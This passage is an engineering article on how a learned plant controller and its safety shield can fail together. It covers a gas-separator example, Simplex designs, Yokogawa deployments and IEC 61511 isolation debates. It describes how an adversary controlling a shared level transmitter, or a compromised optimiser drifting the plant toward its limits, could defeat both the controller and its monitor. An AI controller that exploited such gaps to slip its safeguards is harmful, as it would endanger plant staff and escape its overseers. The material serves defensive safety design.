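# Common-cause dependencies between a learned controller and its safety shield

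## The learned controller, its shield and the meaning of a common cause

A learned controller is a trained control policy, usually a neural network, that sets valves, set points or switches in a running plant. Nobody can check such a network against every condition the plant might meet, so engineers often pair it with a shield, a simpler mechanism that monitors the plant and overrides the controller before the plant leaves its safe region. A shield is also called a safety filter or runtime assurance. It is attractive because the safety argument can rest on the shield, however opaque the network is.

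That argument holds only as long as the two parts do not fail together. A controller and its shield sit in the same plant, and they commonly read the same instruments, run on the same or neighbouring computers, and get their software from the same engineer's workstation. A single event in any of those places can make both fail. Safety engineers call an event a common cause if it makes two or more parts fail together when the design relied on them failing separately.

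### A separator and its three layers

A vessel at a gas field receives a mixture of gas and liquid under high pressure. The gas leaves at the top, while the liquid collects at the bottom and drains through an outlet valve into equipment built for a much lower pressure. Only the liquid above the outlet keeps the gas from leaving that way too. If the liquid level drops to the outlet, high-pressure gas rushes through the valve into pipes and tanks that cannot hold it, and one of them may burst. Process engineers call this gas blow-by.

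The learned controller is a policy that receives level, pressure and flow readings once a second and returns a position for the outlet valve. It is meant to balance holding the level near a target against keeping the downstream flow smooth when a slug of liquid arrives. The shield checks each proposed valve position. If a position would take the level to a point from which it cannot recover, the shield closes the valve and hands control of it to a conventional level controller. The safety system beneath both, which the standards call a safety instrumented system, is separately specified equipment that closes its own shutdown valve at one fixed low level. The valve commands travel through the control system, the ordinary automation that runs the rest of the plant.

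The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. The vessel has a cross-section of 4 square metres, and the outlet valve passes 0.04 cubic metres a second when fully open, so the level falls by 1 cm a second if nothing flows in. The valve takes 20 seconds to travel from fully open to shut. The safety system trips if the level falls to 30 cm above the outlet, and the shield's task is to keep the level above that point.

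### One cycle of the shield

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield as a function that takes the plant's state and the controller's proposed command and outputs the command the plant receives. That output must keep the plant safe and should otherwise stay as close as possible to the controller's proposal.

In defining "safe", Hobbs and colleagues separate the allowed states, which break no limit now, from the states that can be kept within the limits permanently by some available control action. Their example is a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car's state is allowed because it has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. A shield therefore has to work with the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still keep the plant safe.

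For the separator one can write the recoverable set down. Let *v* be the valve opening, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open), and assume the worst case, in which the inflow has stopped. Suppose the shield loses two seconds before the valve starts to move; the level drops by 2*v* cm in that time. Closing then takes 20*v* seconds at an average of half the starting flow, which costs another 10*v*² cm. So the state is recoverable if

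level ≥ 30 + 2*v* + 10*v*² (in centimetres).

The shield needs 42 cm when the valve is fully open and 33.5 cm when it is half open. Because of the squared term, which also appears in the formula for a car's braking distance, the shield needs both the level and the valve position to determine whether the separator is safe.

The following cycle starts with the level at 38 cm, the valve half open, and a policy output that would open it fully.

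1. The shield reads the instruments: level 38 cm, valve at 50 per cent.
2. It estimates the state, the quantities that determine what the plant will do next. Here that is close to copying out two readings, although a level transmitter that works from a pressure difference already needs a figure for the density of the liquid. Larger plants need a state estimator, software that computes the condition of the plant from measurements and a model.
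3. It predicts what the proposed command would do. In one second the valve reaches 55 per cent and the level drops to about 37.5 cm.
4. It compares the prediction with the recoverable set. At 55 per cent the formula requires 34.1 cm, so the predicted state is recoverable.
5. It passes the command.

If the policy keeps issuing the same command, the shield passes it twice more. On the fourth cycle the shield predicts a level of 35.6 cm with the valve at 70 per cent. The formula requires 36.3 cm, so the shield replaces the command with the fallback. The real level is still more than 6 cm above the trip point, and an operator looking at the screen would see nothing wrong.

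An engineer can work out the recoverable set in advance, as above, or have the shield simulate the fallback in every cycle. Hobbs and colleagues recommend simulation for systems too complex to solve beforehand, though it is more sensitive to noise and model error. Shields also differ in when they return control of the valve to the policy. An unlatched shield does so as soon as the danger has passed, while a latched one waits for a separate release condition, such as an operator's decision.

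*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) gives the most exact statement of what a shield can guarantee. CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, computers that act on physical equipment. In the paper's scheme, the controller proposes one command and a second program extends it into a plan, a sequence of commands that ends somewhere safe. A decision module simulates the plan. If the plan passes, the module stores it and sends out its first command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the module continues with the plan it stored in the previous cycle. A stored plan must be permanently safe, meaning that the plant stays within its limits even if the last command repeats for ever. In the separator, a plan that ends by shutting the outlet valve fails this test, because liquid keeps arriving and will eventually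 leave with the gas at the top, so the fallback has to hand over to a conventional level controller.

From these definitions Mehmood and colleagues prove that the plant remains safe whatever the controller outputs, even if its policy is badly trained or malicious, provided that the decision module is correct and starts from a safe plan. The proof assumes that the decision module receives the true state of the plant, and the only uncertainty it allows is in how the plant responds. It doesn't cover a wrong level reading or a wrong model, a limitation that Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge and consider no greater than that of traditional control theory. They add that designers can put the unverified controllers on dedicated hardware so that a crash does not bring down an operating system the decision module also needs. The theorem covers bad commands but not faults in shared equipment, and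 all the dependencies between a controller and its shield enter through gaps of this kind.

### Simplex, model-based shields and barrier functions

The Simplex architecture is the oldest of the common forms of shield. In it, a monitor switches the plant between the advanced controller's commands and those of a trusted backup. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System works this way, with a human as the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016 it pulled a jet out of a dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground after the student pilot had passed out. The design is still current. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) puts a Simplex layer at the bottom of its proposal for assuring systems that contain large language and vision models.

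Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and reward, use "shield" in a narrower sense. They use a model of the plant, usually one with a finite number of states, to compute which actions in each state leave a way to remain safe, and the shield blocks the others. The shield can also block actions during training, so that the policy does not have to cause accidents to learn.

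A control barrier function replaces the switch with a restriction that tightens gradually. The designer chooses a quantity that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, and limits how fast it can shrink, with the limit falling to zero as the quantity does. If the maximum rate is 5 per cent of the remaining margin per second, and ignoring the travel time of the separator's valve, the level may fall by 1 cm a second when it is 20 cm above its limit, but by only 0.2 cm a second at 4 cm. An optimiser then picks the permitted command nearest to the policy's command, which avoids the abrupt back-and-forth that a switch can produce.

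All of these need a state and a model. The differences between them matter less here than where the state and model come from.

### Learned controllers in working plants

At Yokkaichi in Japan, ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, in a distillation column. The column's liquid level had been hard to control automatically, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every fifteen minutes. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, trained a reinforcement-learning policy on a simulator of the plant, and Yokogawa (2022) reported that the policy had then run the column for 35 consecutive days (the plant belonged to JSR at the time). Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the policy after almost a year of operation. The policy is still in service, and in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical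 plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, the ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura reports more than four years of routine operation without problems from the model.

Before giving the policy direct control of the valves, the two companies had operators review its recommendations for six months and type in the ones they accepted. Sakura says "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". When the engineers gave the policy control, they bounded it with rule-based limits, kept the control system's existing alarms and interlocks active (an interlock is a fixed rule that blocks or stops an action under set conditions), and left the operators able to switch the policy off.

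In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated customer story, plant staff mention their safety instrumentation and explain that if things go wrong they can stop the policy and return to normal operation. For these two valves, though, normal operation had meant a person controlling them from a screen, because conventional automation had already failed at the task. The staff also recall that during the 35 days operators telephoned several times to ask whether they could stop the policy, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They have since grown comfortable with it. Still, a person who cannot tell an ingenious move from a faulty one is a weak monitor, so safety depends more on the rule-based limits and the interlocks.

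A larger installation followed in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several learned agents had gone into service at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, where they jointly control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* describes simulator training, a stepwise rollout and a final connection to Yokogawa's CENTUM VP control system that left the plant's interlocks intact. It also reports preliminary savings of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and amine, the solvent that absorbs the acid gases. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that the connection was meant to make use of the plant's existing safety functions, and that a detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement.

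An intact interlock is useful, but there is little public information on whether it would survive the event that misleads the policy. Yokogawa's 2022 description of the Yokkaichi test shows that the two shared at least one part, CENTUM VP, which carried the policy's commands and also performed interlocking functions in cooperation with emergency shutdown equipment. In their accounts of that plant, neither company states whether the interlocks read the same level transmitter as the policy, whether the rule-based limits run on the policy's own computer, or whether one workstation can alter both. The answers may well be reassuring, but they can't be inferred from the statement that "existing interlocks stayed active".

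Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, consider a plant that has no independent safety function, where a monitor can take control away from an AI and return it to the old control logic. Such a plant needs evidence that the monitor detects trouble in time, that the old logic can then keep the plant safe, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old logic to fail. They point to existing theory, including barrier functions, for the first two claims. They describe the third as familiar from other safety work, "if not trivial", but do not develop it further. For a learned controller that shares half its equipment with its shield, establishing this third claim is most of the work.

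### What counts as a common cause

The term covers two situations that behave quite differently.

Suppose the separator's shield has two level transmitters of its own, so that one can fail without harm, but both connect to the same pipe. If wax blocks that pipe, the shield loses both. The learned controller uses another instrument and keeps holding the level, so the plant can stay unprotected until somebody finds the blockage or the controller makes a mistake. Regular testing helps a great deal because it can find the failed transmitters before the shield has to act.

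Now suppose the policy and the shield share one transmitter, which freezes at a reading well above the target while the true level is normal. The policy opens the valve to lower the level, and keeps opening it further because the reading does not change. The shield uses the same reading, calculates a large safety margin and allows every command. The freeze both creates the danger and disables the protection against it, leaving no time between the two for a test to detect the fault.

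Reliability engineers have long had tools for redundant parts that fail together, notably the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that they assume also affect its partners. These tools make estimates of a protection's reliability more realistic, but by themselves they do not capture the case of the frozen transmitter, where the protection fails just when it is needed.

The F-16 system shows that even a careful design can contain such a coupling. Hobbs and colleagues list a requirement that the automatic recovery must not start if a subsystem supporting it has failed. The rule is sensible, because a recovery that relied on a failed inertial navigation unit might roll the aircraft inverted and pull it down into the ground. But any failure that both misleads the pilot and triggers this rule would remove the protection when the pilot needs it.

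Each of these events can also result from either a fault or a compromise. A fault is an unintended failure or error, caused for example by wax, corrosion or a mistyped constant. In a compromise, an adversary controls a component and chooses when and how it misbehaves. A fault may freeze the transmitter at any value. If that value is below the target, the policy closes the valve and the vessel fills, which is a nuisance and perhaps another kind of hazard, but not gas blow-by. An adversary who controls the reading will pick a value above the target and doesn't need access to the valve, because the policy will open it in response to the reading.

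### The accident rate of the pair

A short formula keeps these things apart:

accident rate = *f* × *p* + *c*

Here *f* is the number of demands a year, a demand being an occasion on which the shield has to act. The letter *p* stands for the shield's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when it has to. And *c* is the yearly rate of causes that defeat controller and shield together. The blocked pipe belongs in *p*, because it makes the shield less likely to answer a demand that arises for some other reason. The frozen transmitter belongs in *c*. (If a working safety system lies underneath, an "accident" of the pair is a demand on that system and not yet a burst tank.)

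As an illustration, if the shield faces one demand a year and fails once in a hundred demands, and common causes occur 0.02 times a year, the accident rate is 1 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 a year, or about one accident every 33 years.

| Change | *f* | *p* | *c* | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Shield ten times better | 1 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.021 |
| Shield that never fails on its own | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
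| Half as many common causes | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Ten times as many demands | 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Making the shield ten times better removes less than a third of the risk, and even a flawless shield leaves 0.02. Halving the common causes reduces the risk as much as perfecting the shield. The case for a better algorithm therefore depends on *c* being small compared with *f* × *p*, which a designer cannot know without estimating *c*. The standards also limit how small a *p* an owner may claim for a protection inside the ordinary control system, so in practice the owner may not be able to claim a lower *p* for a better shield.

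Winther and Fredriksen argue that adding an AI to a plant with an independent safety function is primarily a reliability problem, because if the AI misbehaves, the safety function stops the plant and the owner loses production. Given the last row of the table, this seems a little too optimistic. A policy that calls on the protection ten times as often multiplies *f* × *p* by ten, even if the protection itself is unchanged. Their design addresses this with a monitor that returns the plant to the old control logic before the safety function has to act, but the monitor is then doing safety work by keeping *f* low.

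Operating experience provides little information about *c* unless there is a great deal of it. Even if we generously count Sakura's four years as free of common-cause events, they exclude only rates above 0.75 a year at the usual level of confidence, because a plant with a steady rate of 0.75 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of having no events in that time. Supporting a figure of 0.02 in the same way would take about 150 plant-years without an event. Estimates of *c* therefore have to come mostly from analysing what the parts share.

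All of this assumes that *c* is a rate, which is reasonable for faults. Wax and corrosion don't depend on the state of the plant, and the frequency of the faults they cause settles over many vessels and years. Compromises have no such stable frequency, because they depend on who wants to attack, which weaknesses they have found and what the defenders did last year. One newly discovered weakness can expose every plant with the same equipment in the same week.

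Multiplying *f* by *p* is also invalid when an adversary chooses the time of a demand, because both figures are averages over the year. Suppose technicians bypass the shield for testing for eight hours a year. A demand at a random time has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of falling within those hours, and an engineer can add that chance to *p*. But an adversary who can read the maintenance schedule will create the demand during the test. They could also wait for the afternoon when the inflow stops and the level is already low.

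For a compromise, the useful question is whether an adversary who controls a given component can cause the accident. In the separator, an adversary who controls only the policy's computer cannot, because the shield will replace the harmful commands, provided that computer gives no access to the shield. An adversary who controls a level transmitter that both the policy and the shield read can defeat them both. The answer depends on how the engineers have connected the parts, not on how often attackers try.

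## Four views on how much the controller and shield may share

Engineers disagree about how much a controller and its safety shield may share. Some would let them share nothing. Others would accept a common platform if someone proves that a partition keeps the two apart. A third group would let both read the same instruments, provided the shield is designed to withstand wrong readings. A fourth would not count the shield as protection, because a separate safety system lies beneath it.

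Much of this argument is older than learned controllers and concerns the control system and the safety system. It also applies to a learned controller and its shield, with one important difference. The separator's safety system needs no input from the policy, since it only reads one level and closes one valve. The shield has to receive every command the policy proposes, so it can never be completely unconnected from the policy.

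### Share nothing

The usual starting point for separation is IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety systems. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide for owners who buy or run integrated equipment, gives five reasons in the context of that standard for keeping the safety system apart:

1. Fewer failures strike both systems, and a failure of the control system does less to the safety system.
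2. Engineers stay free to change, maintain, test and document the control system.
3. Assessors can validate the safety system more easily.
4. Owners can restrict access to the safety system, so that revisions to control functions or data do not affect it.
5. It takes less analysis to show that people have designed, verified and managed both systems properly.

Only two of these concern failures or attacks. The others concern the work of changing a plant and proving it safe, and they matter more when the controller is learned. The 61508 Association notes that engineers change control systems far more often than safety systems. A learned policy will probably widen that gap, since its owner may retrain it after a change of feed or equipment. If the shield is a block of code in the same controller, every retraining creates doubt about whether the shield is still the one the assessor approved.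 Putting the shield on separate hardware largely avoids this problem.

The best argument for having the controller and shield share less may be that it reduces the analysis. The owner has to estimate the rate of common causes from what the two share, so a part they do not share needs no estimate.

This view gained legal force through security regulation. In *The impact of safety instrumented system isolation*, an article for the automation magazine *InTech*, Jamal and Daniels observe that most regulation of safety-system security followed Triton, a 2017 malware attack on safety systems in the Middle East. *Essential Cybersecurity Controls*, issued by Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority in 2018, requires the isolation of safety systems and a strict limit on external storage media. In the United States, the consultancy E2G also reads the process-safety rules as requiring separation.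 Its *Engineering 101* calls independence a requirement, "not a preference", because both layers can fail at once if they share sensors, final elements (the valves or switches that act) or the logic solver (the computer that decides whether to trip).

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a milder view. Its *Securing Operational Technology* advises plants to place the highest trust in the safety zone (a zone is a group of devices behind one controlled network boundary) and to consider hardwired signals between critical packaged equipment and the main control system. For a shield, hardwiring is about as close as possible to sharing nothing with the controller. If the policy's computer sends its proposed valve position as a current on a pair of wires, the current can carry a bad number but not a program, so an adversary on that computer cannot get into the shield through those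 wires.

Nuclear regulators also require differences in design. The American rule 10 CFR 50.62 requires pressurised-water reactors to have a second system that starts the emergency feedwater and trips the turbine if the reactor fails to shut down. This system must be diverse from and independent of the main trip system. But the requirement covers only the equipment from the sensor output to the device that acts, so both systems can use the same sensors.

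Control and safety systems in separate cabinets can still contain the same components. The British safety regulator, HSE (2019), listed the growing use of off-the-shelf commercial technology in both kinds of system among the changes that had made cyber attack a credible threat to safety. If two suppliers use the same operating system, one newly discovered weakness in it can expose both products.

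### Share a platform and prove the partition

By 2017 the market was moving away from full separation. The 61508 Association described air-gapped systems as a legacy concept and integrated ones as increasingly prevalent, though few systems yet ran control and safety in one logic solver. The Association distinguishes four arrangements, as do Jamal and Daniels, but the two sets match only in part.

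| Arrangement in the 61508 guide | What the control and safety systems share | Nearest class in the *InTech* article |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing, and the suppliers often differ too | Isolated |
| Interfaced | One data link between the logic solvers, typically a simple serial one | Interfaced |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the engineering workstation | Integrated, either restricted or open |
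| Common | The logic solver, and possibly the rack that holds the input and output modules | None |

The guide classifies plants by the equipment their control and safety systems share, while the article classifies them by the traffic that can pass between the two systems. In the restricted arrangement, firewalls and similar measures limit access from the control system to the safety system. The open arrangement has no such limits, and Jamal and Daniels consider it a breach of both IEC 61511 and the Saudi rules.

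In their account of the interfaced arrangement, the link carries trip events and instrument readings from the safety system to the control system, but it can also carry requests in the other direction, including requests to bypass a protection. An adversary in the control system could send such a request too. Whether the request takes effect depends on what else the safety system requires, such as someone turning a key.

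Both men wrote as employees of Saudi plant owners, and their list of isolation's drawbacks is the most practical argument for a shared platform. Staff still have to extract event records from an isolated safety system, change its configuration and install its security updates. Without a network, they often use USB drives, which are hard to protect. The Saudi rules that require isolation also restrict these drives. The owner has to maintain two complete sets of defences, which takes more working hours, lengthens downtimes and creates more opportunities for oversights. Operators have to watch a second display, which is most harmful during alarms because it divides their attention. Staff also tend to neglect the security of a system they believe nobody can reach.

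Isolation also makes the two systems' instruments hard to compare, as Jamal and Daniels point out. In the separator, comparing them is the easiest way to catch the frozen transmitter, because the policy's instrument would show a level well above target while the safety system's showed it falling toward 30 cm. If the safety system cannot send its reading out, no operator sees the difference. A strict isolation rule can therefore make a common cause less likely but harder to notice.

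Suppliers also make a positive case for integrated systems. Separate systems are likely to come from different vendors and design teams, which the 61508 Association says gives some assurance that common causes have been dealt with implicitly. A supplier who makes both has to deal with them explicitly. It typically builds different hardware or software into the safety part, often with dedicated processors and input/output modules, and has an outside body certify the result. The owner gets one development environment and one combined record of events. Jamal and Daniels expect this to be less complicated and probably much cheaper than joining two products by hand. Fewer hand-built connections should also mean fewer engineering errors, though neither they nor the guide gives any figures.

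Certification does not show which arrangement is more independent. According to the 61508 Association, all of them, from the air gap to the shared logic solver, come with a third-party certificate to the second edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The association's guide warns that the common arrangement, where control and safety code may run in the same processor, needs significant additional technical and organisational measures. It also warns that one team may end up engineering and modifying both systems, and calls for separate documents and test procedures, and preferably separate teams.

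A learned controller makes the proof easier in one respect, because the supplier does not need to understand the neural network to show that the policy cannot alter the shield's memory or settings, delay the shield or take over its outputs. A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into several virtual ones, can provide this partition. But the platform's certificate does not cover what the owner loads onto it, such as the shield's model of the vessel. A partition also does not help if the controller and shield receive the same wrong level reading.

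### Share measurements and design for wrong ones

Researchers in safe control often accept that the controller and shield will share sensor readings. A vessel has room for only so many instruments, and a shield that has less information than the policy must be more cautious than the plant requires. The researchers therefore estimate how wrong a reading might be and design the shield to allow for that error.

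If the separator's level transmitter can be off by up to 3 cm, the shield adds 3 cm to its formula and requires a reading of at least 33 + 2*v* + 10*v*². With the valve fully open, that is 45 cm, up from 42. In the earlier run, which started at 38 cm with the valve half open, the shield would have taken over on the second cycle instead of the fourth. The shield intervenes more often, but the guarantee now covers every error of up to 3 cm, whether wax or an adversary causes it. A frozen transmitter can be off by far more, so researchers handle such errors by comparing several instruments. A theorem on observability states how many instruments an adversary can control before no computation can recover the true state.

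Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, allow considerably more sharing. Lui Sha, one of the co-authors, originated the Simplex architecture. Shield designers normally refuse to use anything a learned component produces, and certification standards for cars and aircraft support this practice. Bansal and colleagues argue that the refusal reduces performance and is unnecessary under stated conditions.

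Their example is a self-driving car. In the older design, Perception Simplex, learned software drives the car, and a conventional detector finds obstacles with lidar, which measures distance by laser. The detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. From this the designers calculate a speed below which the car can always stop in time. If the learned software misses an obstacle, the safety layer brakes to a halt. But it has no information about where the lanes are, so it also halts for harmless objects beside the road.

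Synergistic Simplex adds a link in each direction between the learned software and the safety layer. Before overriding an unsafe command, the safety layer uses one link to send the learned software the violated constraint and request another proposal. It accepts the new proposal only if it passes the same check, and otherwise brakes. Like an ordinary shield, this exchange is safe because no command gets through unchecked.

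The controversial link is the one from the learned software to the safety layer. The safety layer uses the learned estimate of the lane boundaries to decide how to respond to obstacles. It brakes for those in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest. To decide which learned outputs a safety layer may use, Bansal and colleagues draw a graph of the software in which an arrow means that a fault in one function can spread to another. The safety layer must not use an output that feeds the function it monitors, since one fault could then affect both. It may use an output if no path connects the function that produces it to the monitored function in either direction. Bansal and colleagues leave outputs that depend on the monitored function for later work, because using them would create a loop.

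The guarantee that survives is that a fault in obstacle detection alone does not cause a collision. If lane detection fails as well, the picture changes. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane fault corrupts the final driving decision, *f*₂ the chance that an obstacle-detection fault does so when nothing stops it, and *f*₃ the chance that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. When both functions have failed, the chance of a corrupted decision is

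- *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ with no safety layer,
- *f*₁ with Perception Simplex,
- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with Synergistic Simplex.

Bansal and colleagues call the increase over the older design marginal, but their algebra shows only that the new figure lies between the other two. With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the three results are 92, 20 and 56 per cent, which is not a marginal difference. They argue more convincingly that neither design was meant to guarantee safety in this case, since a car that cannot find its lane is dangerous with or without the new link.

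How much this matters depends on how often both functions fail together, and Bansal and colleagues' definition of independence is weak here. Lane detection and obstacle detection count as independent because no arrow runs from either to the other. Yet both read the same sensors, as the paper acknowledges, and in the tested car one end-to-end network produced both outputs. A dirty lens could therefore mislead both. The paper excludes this case by assuming that sensors do not fail, which also rules out the separator's frozen transmitter, and leaves sensor failures to other methods.

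In small experiments, the restriction made the car finish its route less often. Bansal and colleagues replayed commands recorded on an empty road in a driving simulator, so the car behaved as though it had missed a parked obstacle. They ran each combination of design and obstacle position ten times. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned software alone hit it every time, and neither design with a safety layer ever did. With the obstacle beside the lane, no design collided, but Perception Simplex finished the route in only one run of ten and Synergistic Simplex in seven. The link used to request a new proposal was tested separately in another simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs. No test combined the two links. All obstacles stood still, and Bansal and colleagues assumed that lane detection was correct, so they never tested the case in which the new link could do harm.

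In a process plant, the rule would let the shield use fairly little. The separator has one learned policy, and nearly everything its network computes feeds the valve command that the shield has to check. The shield therefore could not use an estimate of the liquid level taken from inside the policy, but it could use a separate learned foam detector that the policy does not use.

### Give the shield no safety credit

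The first three positions all assume that somebody will rely on the shield. In *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety*, Koelemij (2026) draws on more than 45 years in process automation to argue that nobody should rely on the controlling side at all. Process safety assumes that every operator, controller, piece of software and sensor will be wrong at some point. The plant has to stay safe when that happens, so a controller should never be its own last protection. AI may optimise, advise and coordinate within limits, provided it is monitored and can be overridden. The protection beneath it has to be deterministic and independently validated, and the AI must not be able to change a trip setting, suppress a safety function or bypass a safeguard.

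A shield is welcome in this scheme as one of the limits on the controller, but the owner does not count it among the protections.

Koelemij worries that a compromised optimiser may make small changes that each look plausible but together use up the margin to danger. A shield does not remove this risk. In the separator, a policy could let the level settle at 36 cm with the valve slightly open. The shield accepts this state because it is recoverable, but a second fault would then need to move the level much less to reach danger. The safety system's trip at 30 cm doesn't prevent the drift either, but it works the same way however the level got there, and it requires neither a model nor information about the policy's objective.

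Suppliers like this arrangement too. Imubit, which sells AI for process plants, describes its technology as an overlay on existing safety infrastructure, with the safety system as an independent layer. Yokogawa left the existing interlocks in place at Yokkaichi and Fadhili. A practical reason for the arrangement is that an owner who makes no safety claim for the shield does not have to defend one without a regulatory framework. IChemE's *The use of AI and machine learning in process plant operation* (2024), the record of a round table held by the British institution of chemical engineers, found no such framework in the UK for judging how safe these products are when they control a plant.

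Giving the shield zero credit is stricter than IEC 61511 requires. Kenexis, a consultancy whose podcast works through the standard clause by clause, explains that an owner may claim the basic control system as a protection layer, and that the open question is when, and for how much credit. The standard caps that credit, which limits what the owner loses by giving it up. Without the credit, though, the risk calculation must assume that the safety system handles every demand the shield would have caught. A policy that makes ten times as many demands therefore requires a safety system ten times as reliable, even if the shield catches nearly all of them in practice.

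### Where the views part

An owner can combine some of these views, for example by keeping the safety system entirely separate while running the shield in a partition next to the policy. The remaining disagreements are mostly about facts.

**Recognising wrong data.** Designing for wrong readings is only worthwhile if the shield can tell that a reading is wrong. With the separator's valve half open, the level falls 10 cm in 20 seconds if nothing flows in. A reading that stays constant during that time suggests a frozen transmitter, but it would also stay constant if the inflow matched the outflow. The shield can distinguish the two cases if it has a trustworthy measurement of the inflow. An adversary who controls the level reading will make it move plausibly, so detection depends on which other instruments they control. The optimists are therefore probably right about many faults, given enough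 spare instruments, but against an adversary the number of spare instruments matters less than whether one weakness gives access to all of them.

**Logical and physical separation.** Regulators have not settled whether a software partition is as good as separate equipment. Jamal and Daniels collected four official or commercial wordings of the isolation requirement that can be read differently. Some people even think the requirement is met by a "black channel", in which safety messages travel over the ordinary network with their own checks. NCA's *Operational Technology Cybersecurity Controls* (2022), which extend the 2018 rules, require owners to segment safety systems "logically or physically" from other networks, which appears to accept either. The two are not equivalent against common causes, because a software partition does nothing about a failed power supply or an overheated cabinet.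 Against an adversary, it is only as secure as the software that enforces it, and Jamal and Daniels warn that firewalls can be compromised and struggle to inspect proprietary or encrypted traffic.

**Procedures around a shared tool.** If one engineering workstation programs both systems, the 61508 Association expects access protection that prevents *inadvertent* changes to the safety system, with separate workstations as an option. This works well against an engineer who opens the wrong project by mistake but poorly against someone who has stolen the engineer's login, and the Triton attackers did work through an engineering workstation. NCA asks for dedicated workstations and for safety controllers to stay in a mode that blocks unauthorised changes, except for limited periods. That mode can still protect the controller after the workstation is compromised, provided that software cannot switch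 it.

**Difference in design.** Advocates of separate suppliers and advocates of embedded diversity both count on different designs failing at different times. A neural network and a one-line formula are very different programs, but engineers may well have trained the network on a simulator and derived the formula from the same equations. Suppose the separator's valve really passes 0.05 cubic metres a second when fully open, a quarter more than the model assumes. The shield should then require 45 cm with the valve fully open, but it still requires 42 cm. The policy was trained with the same wrong valve model, so its training would not have led it to keep a greater distance.

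**The layer beneath.** If the safety system works whatever happens above it, sharing between policy and shield can lead to lost production but not to a burst tank. However, *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026), by the system integrator Capula, calls the assumption that control and safety systems cannot fail together "no longer defensible" in a digitally connected plant. This is consistent with Koelemij, who demands architectural separation for that very reason, but it means that an owner cannot take the separation for granted. In the separator, the safety system catches the frozen transmitter if it has its own level instrument, but if its trip relies on the same transmitter, it will read a safe level while the gas escapes.

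## Shared sensors

The separator's target level is 60 cm above the outlet. Liquid enters at 0.02 cubic metres a second, and the valve is half open, which lets liquid out at the same rate. A slug of liquid has just raised the level to 70 cm when the only level transmitter, which both the policy and the shield read, freezes. The policy opens the valve further because 70 cm is above target, and leaves it open because the reading doesn't fall.

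| Seconds after the freeze | Valve opening | True level | Reading | Level the shield requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70 cm | 70 cm | 33.5 cm |
| 10 | 100% | 67.5 cm | 70 cm | 42 cm |
| 61 | 100% | 42 cm | 70 cm | 42 cm |
| 85 | 100% | 30 cm | 70 cm | 42 cm |
| 145 | 100% | 0 cm | 70 cm | 42 cm |

After 61 seconds the shield should act, but it still calculates a margin of 28 cm and passes the command. If the safety system has its own transmitter, it closes its own valve after 85 seconds. If it relies on the frozen transmitter, gas enters the outlet less than two and a half minutes after the freeze. Switching off the policy would not help, because the conventional level controller that takes over reads the same 70 cm and also opens the valve.

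A less aggressive policy still empties the vessel, but more slowly. If it responds to the reading with a steady 60 per cent opening, outflow slightly exceeds inflow and the vessel empties in about twelve minutes.

A transmitter whose reading sticks exactly at the target can become dangerous when the target changes. Mike Boudreaux, of the automation supplier Emerson, relays a case from Ed Marszal of Kenexis in which one flow transmitter on a refinery heater served both the flow controller and the low-flow shutdown. Insulation fell off the impulse lines, the thin pipes that carry the process pressure to the instrument. The lines froze, and the reading stuck at its old value. When an operator later lowered the flow target, the reading stayed above it, so the controller kept closing the valve until the flow stopped. The shutdown used the same reading, which still showed normal flow, so it did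 not trip the heater, and the fluid in the tubes overheated and exploded.

### Worse than a dead spare

Suppose a transmitter freezes at a dangerously high reading once every 25 years on average, and technicians test it once a year. A freeze then goes undetected for half a year on average, so the probability that the transmitter is stuck at a random moment is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02.

If the shield has this transmitter to itself and faces one demand a year, it misses 0.02 demands a year. If the policy reads the transmitter too, every freeze creates its own demand, and the shield misses 0.04 a year. Monthly tests cut the first rate to about 0.0017 but leave the second at 0.04, because the accident happens within minutes of the freeze. Sharing the transmitter therefore rules out the cheapest way of making protection more reliable, which is to test more often. If the shield had a second transmitter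 of its own that could trigger the fallback alone, one frozen transmitter would not disable it.

### What IEC 61511 permits

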